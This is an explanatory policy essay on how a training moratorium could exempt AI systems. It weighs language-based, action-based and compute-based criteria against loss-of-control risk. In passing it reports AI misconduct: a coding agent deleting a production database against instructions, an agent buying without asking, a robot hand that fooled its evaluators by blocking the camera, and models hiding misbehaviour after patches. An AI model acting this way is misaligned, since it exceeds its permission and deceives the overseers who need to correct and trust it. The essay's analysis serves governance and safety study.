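# Exempting AI systems from a training moratorium by what they can act on instead of whether they use language

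## What a training halt would exempt, and what loss of control means

A training moratorium is a national or treaty ban on training AI models above some level of scale or capability. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs are good. A moratorium does not by itself shut down models already in use, and it can exempt some classes of system, which developers may keep training.

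An open letter in 2023 called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. A draft bill from the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quotes the letter but would halt the building of data centres rather than training. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all said that AI development needs to slow down.

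A week later two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed a national halt. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has written rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors' summary lists no exemptions. The ban covers systems that match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which leaves out a program that excels only at chess, but the summary does not limit the pause in this way.

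### Why drafters want exemptions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a much fuller draft in November 2025, for a treaty that would at first be between the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit developers use to measure a run's total computation). The draft's limits on research would still exempt narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and an international technical body could authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes.

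MIRI grants that AI brings real benefits and that states do not want to fall behind their rivals. Developers build a network that spots tumours on scans by the same general method as a chatbot, training it on a lot of data. They also use this method for models that forecast the weather from atmospheric measurements and for much of the software that steers driverless cars. MIRI's summary doesn't mention weather or driving, but the argument applies to both. A halt that covered all these systems would take useful tools away from patients, farmers and passengers, and governments would find it harder to agree to and maintain.

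Each exemption gives a developer who wants to train a forbidden model a reason to describe it as a permitted one. The drafters must also explain what makes the permitted systems safer, which depends on what the halt is supposed to prevent.

### What people mean by loss of control

Sanders told Cappelletti that he feared a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control", and MIRI writes of machines that "go rogue". This danger is usually called loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system and have no clear way to regain that ability.

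Official definitions of loss of control differ on how hard it must be to regain control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, gives two versions. In the main text, systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The glossary keeps the wording of the previous year's edition, "no clear path to regaining control". Suppose engineers could stop a rogue system only by switching off every data centre in a country for a month. They would have a clear path to regaining control, but an extremely costly one, so the case counts as loss of control under the main text and arguably not under the glossary.

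The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI has no such test. It defines loss of control in terms of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, show how broad this definition is. In one of their cases, a coding agent wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. In another, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and Operator bought it without asking. Read literally, the definition covers both cases, because nobody could "reliably direct" either system. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant this, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, a category limited to harms with a significant impact on the EU market.

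Academic writers are no more united:

- *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) has a low bar. Control is gone once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, whether or not they could get it back.
- *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes over the main-text wording of the international report precisely because it keeps the term for catastrophic and existential cases, and then builds its classification on the gap between "extremely costly" and "impossible".
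- Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most of this literature never says what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and the potential for it has existed for a long time.

A treaty would also require countries to agree on what "loss of control" means. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI, though Chinese writers generally understand it as the opposite of control. American and Chinese negotiators would therefore have no shared text to start from.

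One solution is to treat loss of control as a matter of degree, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) does. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works and could estimate the economic cost of only 12. The cheapest came to about $30 billion, far above the threshold of roughly $1.4 billion below which they call an outcome a "deviation". They took that threshold from a US government risk assessment, which used it for a national-level cyberattack on data, and adjusted it for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios are "bounded" loss of control, which people could eventually contain at great cost, and the four that end in human extinction are "strict". Twelve imagined scenarios are thin evidence of how writers use the term and no evidence of how likely these outcomes are, but they do suggest that the stricter wording is closer to what most writers have in mind. That wording also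 suits a moratorium, since no government would halt an industry over an unwanted purchase.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. Limiting what a system can do by itself offers little protection against passive loss, because the system may only give advice that people choose to follow.

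Misuse differs from loss of control because a person is still directing the model. When a criminal has a model write malicious software, the harm comes from the criminal's purpose. Bengio and colleagues list malicious use as one category of risk and place loss of control in another, among malfunctions. The two overlap when someone deliberately sets a system to escape oversight, which they also count as a possible route to loss of control. A model that designs proteins and is connected to nothing has very little means of escaping anyone's control, but a person could use one of its designs to make a toxin. Such a model might deserve an exemption from a halt aimed at loss of control and still need rules of its own.

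### Models, systems and the means to act

A model is a trained network, and a system is that network together with the software, tools and machines connected to it. When a network only answers questions in a chat window, a person who asks about flights to Lisbon reads the answer and decides what to do. If a developer connects the same network to a web browser and a bank account, the system can book the flight itself, book the wrong one, or spend the money on something else, even though the network has not changed. A training moratorium governs the network, but the browser and account are added later, often by a different company.

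**Modality** is the kind of data a model takes in or produces. AlphaFold 3, for example, takes in descriptions of molecules and produces their three-dimensional structures. Bengio and colleagues count computer code as text, along with ordinary language, and count robotic actions as a modality. Anyone who wants to exempt models by modality has to decide whether to adopt each of these classifications.

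A system's **action space** is the set of outputs or moves available to it, such as the legal moves in a game of Go. **Action-space breadth** is how many different kinds of effect those actions can produce, not how many actions there are. A Go program can choose among 361 points on an empty board, but every choice has the same kind of effect, so a system with only three commands (send an email, pay a bill, run a program) has far greater breadth. **Real-world coupling** is how directly and irreversibly a system's actions change things outside its own software environment. A system that controls a laboratory robot is more tightly coupled than a Go program because it mixes physical chemicals that can't be separated again, while a Go program only changes a stored position that can be reset.

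The last two terms come from Stix and colleagues. An **affordance** is a resource or opportunity a system has for affecting the world. For example, a system that writes perfect emails cannot send any without a connection to an email server. A **permission** is an authorisation that sets how far a system may use an affordance it has. A system with access to a social media site, for instance, may be allowed to read posts but not publish them. The difference matters for enforcing a limit because removing an affordance means cutting a connection, whereas a permission may be just a setting that an administrator can change quickly.

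### Three criteria and three questions

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. A system must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the access and the opportunity. An exemption would ideally go to any system that is sure to fail at least one of these. But evaluators cannot yet measure capabilities or propensities reliably, so drafters have to fall back on something easier to observe. There are three candidates:

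- The **language criterion** exempts a model if its developers do not train it on natural language or if it cannot produce natural language.
- The **action criterion** exempts a system if its action space is narrow and its real-world coupling weak.
- The **compute criterion** limits training by the amount of computation a developer uses, with exemptions only for named uses.

The language and compute criteria apply to the model, while the action criterion applies to the system around it. The criteria can give different results for the same project. A very large weather model that doesn't use language would be exempt under the language criterion and probably under the action criterion, but under a compute limit it would be exempt only if weather forecasting were on the list of named uses.

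The choice between these criteria depends on three questions. The first is which criterion tracks the risk. A rule can go wrong by exempting a system that later escapes control, or by forbidding a tumour detector that never could, and the first mistake is much worse. The second is which criterion a treaty can define clearly enough that American and Chinese officials would apply it to the same systems in the same way. "Natural language" may or may not include computer code, "narrow" needs a cut-off, and "medical purposes" can be interpreted broadly. The third is which criterion an inspector can check. An inspector in a data centre can count chips and ask for training records, but cannot directly see what a customer will connect to the finished model two years later.

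## The case for exempting models that do not use language

The 2023 open letter asked AI labs to pause for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought that far too short. In a TIME essay that March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs that would also bind governments and militaries. He wrote that if he had complete freedom to write the laws, he might make one exemption, for AIs trained "solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology", without text from the internet, and not to the level "where they start talking or planning". He would drop the exemption and shut everything down if it complicated the issue even remotely.

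Yudkowsky's exemption covers only systems that are trained for biology, are not trained on internet text, and do not talk or plan. The language criterion keeps only the conditions on text and talking, so it is much more permissive. For example, a program that learns chess without any English would meet the language criterion but not Yudkowsky's conditions, because it plans and has nothing to do with biology. Supporters of the language criterion therefore can't rely on Yudkowsky's proposal alone. They also need a reason why language in particular matters, and MIRI later provided most of that reason.

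### What an AI learns from text

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* starts from a situation MIRI does not want, in which governments have put all frontier AI development into one international project and banned the rest. MIRI expects this to end in catastrophe too, but asks how such a project could get useful medical research out of AI with as little risk as possible.

MIRI bases its answer on the premise that everything an AI has to learn adds to the danger, and that some subjects add much more than others. It guesses that the most dangerous are computer programming, computer science, AI research, human psychology, the prediction of individual people, game theory and decision theory. An AI that understands programming and AI research could improve itself or build a successor. One that understands psychology could predict what its overseers will do and perhaps manipulate them.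 Game theory is about how to act in a conflict, and decision theory would help an AI reason about its own goals and what they imply in the long run. A sufficiently powerful AI could work all of this out for itself, as people did, but MIRI expects an AI that studies these subjects to become dangerous sooner.

Large language models learn about programming, AI research and people all at once, because developers train them to predict the next piece of text from the internet, which is full of programs, AI papers and arguments between people. Predicting text means predicting whoever wrote it. To continue a landlord's angry letter, for instance, a model needs some representation of what landlords want and what they do when they don't get it.

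MIRI advises against training a model even on biology papers alone, because papers often mention the larger world and contain enough detail to reveal a lot about their human authors. In a typical paper, the authors might admit that they dropped six mice from the analysis, thank a drug company for funding and answer a rival laboratory's criticism. A model that learns to predict such passages also learns about careers, money and rivalry.

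MIRI's idea for getting round this has three steps:

1. A weak AI reads the medical papers and extracts only the medical facts and ideas, which it writes down in a special-purpose language.
2. Developers train a new AI on those facts alone, so that it does not learn about human psychology, reprogramming itself or the existence of a larger world.
3. They make the new AI more capable little by little, and at the first warning sign they stop.

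The extractor in step 1 has to be a language model, so the language criterion would not exempt it. This may not matter much, because a training moratorium would leave models like GPT-3, and much better ones, in use. MIRI describes GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as not smart enough to kill anyone.

Step 3 is harder to write into a treaty. MIRI has in mind the kind of warning signs that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, already showed routinely, but it does not list them. MIRI argues that developers must stop and not just fix the problem because they rarely understand why a model misbehaves. They usually try patches until the bad behaviour disappears, but it can also seem to disappear because the AI has started to hide it.

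MIRI also acknowledges a limit to its idea. "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world", it writes, and an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually infer that world. In a drug trial, for example, patients who take a dummy pill often feel better because they expect to. A model that sees only doses and outcomes would struggle to predict this without representing something like the patients' expectations, which are part of human psychology. So leaving out language delays the point at which a model becomes general and dangerous, but a developer who keeps going will still reach it. MIRI hopes the delay might be long enough to find cures for cancer and many age-related disorders.

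MIRI has no experimental evidence of how long the delay would be, and it doesn't recommend the project. It says it could count "on one or two hands" the people it would trust to run such a project, and it doubts that governments should rely on its judgment of who those people are. It advises halting development altogether.

### What supporters can take from MIRI's argument

A supporter of the language criterion can accept all this and still make a decent argument from capability, one of the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues name. To evade control, a system probably has to represent that it is an AI, that people can switch it off, and that software can run on other computers. Language models learn these facts from text, but a model trained only on protein sequences has probably learned none of them.

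This limitation is in the network itself, so it remains when somebody connects the model to new tools. A developer who links a protein model to an email account gets a system that cannot write an email. The developer would have to train the model on language first, and a moratorium could treat that as training a language model, even if it took little computation.

But the argument supports only half of the criterion, which also exempts models that learn from language but cannot produce it. Suppose a developer trains a model on the whole internet but builds it to output only movements for a robot arm. The criterion would exempt this model even though it was trained on all the material that worries MIRI. A careful drafter would therefore exempt only models that neither learn from language nor produce it.

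Computer code causes a similar problem. Programming is the first subject on MIRI's list, but code is not natural language, so a drafter who took the words literally could exempt a model trained only on code. MIRI's argument supports close to the opposite, so the exemption would have to treat code as language.

### The European Commission's test

The European Union already uses language to sort AI models, for a much milder purpose. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, meaning models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A company can't easily tell whether its own model fits that description. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which came out that July, the Commission explains that it could not produce a precise list of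 the abilities that make a model general. It looked instead for conditions that are simple to check, and settled on two:

- The developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train the model.
- The model can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

The compute figure, 10²³ FLOP, is roughly what developers use to train a model with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. By that rule, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens.

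The Commission singles out language because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason". It adds that "[n]o other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities", though it cites no study for this. Models that make images or video are usually narrower, but the Commission includes them because they can make a wide enough variety of pictures to be useful for many tasks. It counts code as text, so a model that works only with software still counts as using language.

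MIRI is mainly concerned with what a model learns from text, whereas the Commission looks at what a model can generate. The Commission's test would therefore miss the internet-trained robot arm, at least at first.

Other governments also define models by their output. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 27 definitions of generative AI and only eight of general-purpose AI, which suggests that officials find it easier to define a model by what it produces than by how general it is. Singapore's framework for generative AI uses output alone, so it covers a small tool that generates content but not a general model that generates none.

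The Commission works through a dozen or so examples, and these are the most useful for a moratorium:

| What the developer trains the model on or for | Training compute | Meets both conditions? | Is it a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad range of text from the internet and elsewhere | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Text, but the model can do only a few things well | 10²² FLOP | No | No |
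| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Making music from prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Playing chess or video games | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| Modelling the weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |

Of the Commission's examples, only the chess and weather models support the language criterion. They are trained with ten times the threshold amount of compute, but the Commission excludes them because they generate no language, images or video. However, they are also narrow, as is every other model the Commission excludes. The Commission gives no example of a model that does many different things without language, so its examples can't show whether language matters once breadth is taken into account.

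If a model fails the test but "exceptionally" displays significant generality and can perform a wide range of tasks, the European Commission treats it as general-purpose anyway. Conversely, a model that passes the test but lacks this generality is not treated as general-purpose, which is why the transcription model is excluded. The Commission describes the test as "not an absolute rule" in its questions and answers on the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

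Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that this test already misses a protein model, although they worry about bioweapons, not loss of control.

A training moratorium could not copy the rule for exceptional models. The Commission regulates models that companies put on the market, so it can look at what a finished model does and change its mind. Under a moratorium, officials have to decide before training begins. If a model that does not use language turned out to be general, the developer would already have trained it.

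Errors in the Commission's test also matter far less than they would in a moratorium, because the test decides which companies have duties, not which may train a model. Companies with a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company must then also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibitions, but they cover practices such as social scoring, not the training of a class of models. A developer whose model the Commission misses avoids some of these duties, but under a moratorium with the same test, that developer could legally train a system that later escapes control.

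The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but seems not to have changed the test. The amendments dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. At the end of July, the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the test as a threshold of 10²³ FLOP together with the ability to generate language, images or audio. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect their duties.

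### Bluffing without words

Two systems from the 2010s misled people without using language, and both were tiny compared with the models a moratorium would cover. The language criterion is therefore much less safe than it would be if systems needed language to mislead people.

The first is Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook. In 2019 it beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, without using language or records of human games. It compared the actions it had taken with the alternatives and shifted towards those that would have won more.

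A program that learns this way will learn to bluff because bluffing increases its winnings. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player makes a final bet of $100. The opponent has a middling hand, which beats any bluff and loses to any strong hand, and must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If the player bets only with strong hands, the opponent always folds and the player wins only the pot. If one bet in three is a bluff, an opponent who calls wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 two thirds of the time. Calling then breaks even on average, so it is no better than folding. For a pot P and a bet B, this happens when bluffs make up B / (P + 2B) of the player's bets.

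Real poker hands are far more complicated than this, but Pluribus bluffed for the same reason. Nobody taught it to bluff, and it needed no concept of a belief or of another mind. So a system without language can hide which cards it holds and profit when people guess wrong.

However, Pluribus is weak evidence about loss of control. Bluffing is part of poker, and the professionals expected it. The program had no information about its developers, and no bet it could make would have stopped them from switching it off. Training it also took very little computation. Brown and Sandholm reported about 12,400 core-hours, which is less than 10¹⁹ FLOP even if each core performed 100 billion operations a second. That is less than one ten-thousandth of the Commission's threshold, so a moratorium on large training runs would not have covered Pluribus, with or without exemptions.

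The other case is more worrying because the system misled the people who were training it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes the training method. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the system at work and picks the better clip in each pair. A separate network learns to predict these choices, and the system learns to do whatever that network scores highly. The researchers estimated that 5,000 judgements take about five hours, or less than four seconds each.

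When OpenAI announced the work, it showed a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand had learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

The hand had no language, and there is no reason to think it had a model of the person watching. The evaluators rewarded what looked like a grasp, and blocking the camera looked like one. Other systems could learn similar tricks wherever people reward them for how their work looks, whether they write essays or weld metal. The fault is in the training method, so removing language from the training data does not correct it.

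On the other hand, the trick was shallow. It worked from one camera angle, and the hand had no way of finding a new trick once the researchers improved the view. A system that represented its overseers could look for another way to fool them after every fix. This gives some support to the language criterion, because text is the richest source of information about what overseers check and what they miss. But a system could also learn about overseers from video. A household robot trained on millions of hours of video would see people watching machines, correcting them and switching them off, as well as a good deal of writing on screens and signs.

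The language criterion would exempt both Pluribus and the robot hand. Both exemptions are right, mostly because a bet at a card table and a grasp in a simulation can do very little harm, whether or not the system uses language. But the criterion would also exempt a language-free system trained with the method of Christiano and colleagues to run a chemical plant. The plant's operators might see normal readings on their screens while the pressure in a tank was rising.

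## The case for exempting systems by what they can act on

The operators of that chemical plant are in danger because the system controls the valves. If engineers disconnected it from the valves and pumps, the same network could still misjudge the pressure, but its mistake would have no effect unless someone acted on it. Supporters of the action criterion argue from such cases that a system can only escape control by affecting something outside itself, so a drafter can ask what each system can affect, whether or not it was trained on language.

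Because the criterion requires a narrow action space and weak real-world coupling, it would not exempt the plant controller, which the language criterion exempts. It would still exempt Pluribus and the simulated robot hand.

### What a dangerous agent needs

A theory in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) supports exempting systems by what they can act on. Building on ideas from the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark, they argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it. An agent is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing.

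All three properties come in degrees, but the dangers described require all of them, so eliminating any one would be "sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". The properties roughly match the capabilities, propensity and access that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as conditions. The language criterion limits intelligence by keeping a model ignorant of certain things, and the action criterion limits affordances.

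Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare an agent without affordances to a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed. They write that such a person, however intelligent, cannot act causally on the world. But real patients can often still move their eyes. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. The comparison therefore holds only for total paralysis, and even a system that only answers yes or no has some influence through the people who read its answers.

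This is awkward for the action criterion, which would limit affordances without eliminating them. The three-part argument is very strong for a system that can affect nothing, but nobody would have a reason to train one. It is weaker for a system that can affect a little, because a drafter can't use the theory to determine how much risk remains when a very intelligent agent can do only a few things.

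Bengio, Cohen and colleagues are more cautious about partial limits. They discuss narrow agents, such as the software that drives a car, whose intelligence they would limit first. Developers train the agent on a limited dataset for one task, or distil it from a general model by training a smaller model to copy part of what the larger one does. They can then also confine the agent's actions to its own domain, "such as driving a car or operating a drug discovery robotic apparatus". Such agents might be safe to operate if the remaining risk is small enough, although several of them could still collude.

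This supports exempting a modest network that drives a car, but it gives much less support to exempting a superhuman general model connected to a car's controls. Their own proposal is a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. They limit both its goals and its affordances because they think safety needs redundancy.

A supporter of the action criterion still has a good practical reason to choose affordances over goals or intelligence. Goals are hard to pin down. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a language model trained only to predict text has no goals, yet a user can make it behave like an agent by writing a goal into the prompt and carrying out whatever it suggests. Intelligence is hard to measure before training and sometimes after it. Affordances are easier to identify because engineers have to build every connection between a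 network and the outside world, so they can usually list them.

### Looking at what surrounds the model

Stix and colleagues make the same choice in their guidance for policymakers. They think that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but that researchers don't yet know enough to write one. There is no agreed list of dangerous capabilities. For example, the 2025 edition of the international report and the EU's code of practice both included deception and self-replication, but the report added persuasion and hacking, while the code added behaviours such as seeking power. Researchers also disagree about what each capability consists of, including whether a system must be able to copy itself before "autonomous replication" becomes dangerous.

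Thresholds are a further problem because companies define them differently. In 2025 Anthropic set one of its thresholds for AI research at the point where a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind set one at the point where a model had substantially accelerated AI progress. A model could pass either test without passing the other, and neither company defined its threshold in terms of loss of control. Separate thresholds would also miss capabilities that could be harmless individually but dangerous in combination.

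Stix and colleagues look at a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is what people use the system for and where they use it. An army could use one system to transcribe old archives and another to select targets, but only the second would be in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context, where a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before anyone can respond. Their initial list of high-stakes environments includes critical infrastructure, the military and AI research.

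Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to schedule its operating theatres. Under that guidance, the hospital would first identify what else could fail if the schedule went wrong. It would then decide which affordances the task needs. The system needs access to the theatre calendar, but not the ability to open cloud computing accounts, which would let it give itself more resources. For each remaining affordance, the hospital would list every action it makes possible and grant only the permissions the task requires. The system might be allowed to propose a change to the calendar but not to cancel an operation.

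This last step is the principle of least privilege, which computer security specialists have long applied to people and programs. Stix and colleagues expect it to reduce the risk of loss of control, all else being equal, but they argue from principle and do not measure the effect. They intend the framework for current and near-future systems because they expect commercial pressure to widen affordances later. They would reject some deployments whatever the safeguards, such as giving an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons.

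### The efficacy matrix

A list of permitted actions does not show whether a system is narrow enough to exempt. To judge that, a drafter needs a scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers one with four dimensions: autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy. Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment, and the paper grades it by combining the size of the impact with the kind of environment.

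Their scale of impact has four levels:

- **Observation only:** the agent cannot change its environment at all.
- **Constrained:** it has few actions, or its actions have small effects that are usually local and temporary.
- **Intermediate:** it can make substantial, lasting changes to several parts of the environment.
- **Comprehensive:** it can reshape the environment in many ways and comes close to controlling it.

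They distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do. In a physical environment, the agent acts directly on tangible objects, and people can't simply reset the result.

Together these give six levels of efficacy, from E.0 to E.5:

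| Environment | Observation only | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated by people | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Except in the observation-only column, each step down or to the right adds one level. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, acts in a simulated environment. It plays superbly, but it can affect only the outcome of a game and cannot change the rules, so its impact is constrained and it gets E.1. A Waymo driverless car acts in a physical environment. It changes the traffic around it in ways that are hard to reverse, though only within transport, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it E.4, meaning intermediate impact. They give E.2 to ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, and E.3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a web browser.

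They call these levels heuristics, for use before anyone has studied a particular system closely. A precise judgement would require analysing the system and the sector it works in. They add that the weights of the three environments may need adjusting, and that speed, scale and reversibility could become separate dimensions.

A moratorium would need at least some of these changes. A robot vacuum cleaner has a small, local effect on a physical environment, so it is E.3 in the matrix, the same level as Claude with a browser. A treaty that exempted everything up to E.2 would forbid training better robot vacuum cleaners. The Waymo car is one level higher. That ranking makes sense for accidents, since a car can kill a pedestrian within seconds, but it seems backwards for loss of control. The police can block a car that ignores its instructions, and the car will eventually run out of power. An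 agent with a browser could copy files, open accounts or pay people to do things for it.

The difference is in breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly capture it in a separate score for generality, on which Claude is one level above the car. They call efficacy a "loose proxy" for an agent's causal power and never suggest that it alone should decide how strictly to treat a system.

The three environments also leave out live computer networks, which may matter most. When an agent transfers money or changes the settings of a live server, no person has to interpret its output, so the environment isn't mediated as the paper defines the term. It isn't a resettable simulation either, and the agent touches no physical object. The paper describes Claude with tools as acting mainly in a mediated environment, with some capacity to shape the world more directly through computer operations. A drafter would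 have to add a fourth row for live networks and decide how many levels it is worth.

### Measuring choice in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used information theory to propose a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings, which is more exact than terms like "constrained" or "intermediate". They wanted to know how animals and robots might choose what to do without a specific goal, and noticed that many useful things, such as money or social status, give their owner more options.

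They treat the path from an agent's actions to its later observations as a communication channel, like a telephone line, and ask how much information the agent could send itself along it. Let A be a sequence of actions and S what the agent observes afterwards. The information that S carries about A is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation before anyone knows the actions, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they do. If the actions make no difference, the two are equal and the result is zero. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) that the agent could achieve by choosing its actions in any way at all:

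Empowerment = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions of A

Empowerment is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Because it is a maximum over all the ways an agent could choose its actions, it depends on what the agent could do, whatever its goals. This suits a rule that doesn't consider goals.

When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*). In one of their examples, an agent in a maze can move in four directions or stay where it is. In five steps it has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same place. On an open floor it can reach only 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. If walls surround it on all sides, it can reach one square,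 and its empowerment is zero. Empowerment is therefore better than a count of moves, because moves that don't change the outcome don't add to it.

Observations cannot carry more information about an agent's actions than the actions contain. An agent with N options at each step can therefore convey at most log₂ N bits per step, a limit that a drafter can calculate without knowing anything about the environment.

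A Go program can play on any of 361 points or pass, so each move has at most 362 options and carries at most log₂ 362 ≈ 8.5 bits. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token it writes carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, and a 200-token message carries at most about 3,300 bits. Actual moves and messages usually carry less, because a Go board has fewer legal moves as it fills up and most of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages are gibberish.

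Much of this seemingly enormous gap comes from treating the whole message as one step. If one token is compared with one move, the language model has only about twice as many bits of choice. The Go program matches the whole message after about 390 moves, or four games at 100 moves a game, but nobody would think it had become as dangerous as a system that can write to anyone. A treaty that used bits would have to fix the length of a step, and the number would still mean little by itself.

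Another difficulty is that Klyubin and colleagues deliberately count only the effects that the agent itself can perceive. In their example, a person can make a particular neuron in his or her own brain fire. A neurosurgeon may notice, but the ability adds nothing to the person's empowerment if he or she never perceives the result. This is reasonable in a theory of how animals choose what to do, but perverse in a safety rule. A plant controller's ability to release gas through a vent would not count if the controller had no sensor there. Inspectors would have to count the outcomes that matter to people, including those the system cannot observe.

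Researchers have recently begun to estimate empowerment for language-model agents. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested their method on text versions of two puzzles where they could also calculate empowerment directly. In one, an agent started in the corner of a five-by-five grid. Its empowerment was lowest when fixed boxes enclosed it, higher when there was a way out, and higher still when it could push the boxes. Across the puzzles, the rank correlation between their estimates and the direct calculation ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. They also applied the method to web browsing and other tools, and found that empowerment correlated strongly with average task performance.

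However, Song and colleagues measure "effective empowerment", which depends on how the agent behaves. It falls when the agent struggles, such as when the researchers add more boxes to the grid. This makes it a useful test of capability that requires no list of goals, but a poor test of access. An incompetent agent with the password to a bank's payment system would score low, and a better model with the same password would score higher. A drafter writing an exemption would want the original maximum, which depends only on the agent's connections.

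Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that empowerment could one day be used to quantify the levels of impact they define. They describe it as ranging from 0 to 1, with constrained agents below 0.33 and comprehensive ones at 0.67 or above. But Klyubin and colleagues measure empowerment in bits, which can exceed 1, so anyone converting it to this scale would first have to choose what to divide by. If they divided by everything that could vary in the agent's environment, a controller for a single light switch would score 1, because the switch is its whole environment, while an agent with unrestricted internet access would score close to 0.

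### Why choice is not enough

Suppose a language model writes a 200-token email and saves it as a draft, then writes the same email again and sends it to a stranger. The choice of words carries at most 3,300 bits of information each time, but the user can delete the draft and cannot reliably take back what the stranger has read. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when small models should hand work over to larger ones, puts these two actions in different risk tiers, based on how reversible an action is and how far its effects spread.

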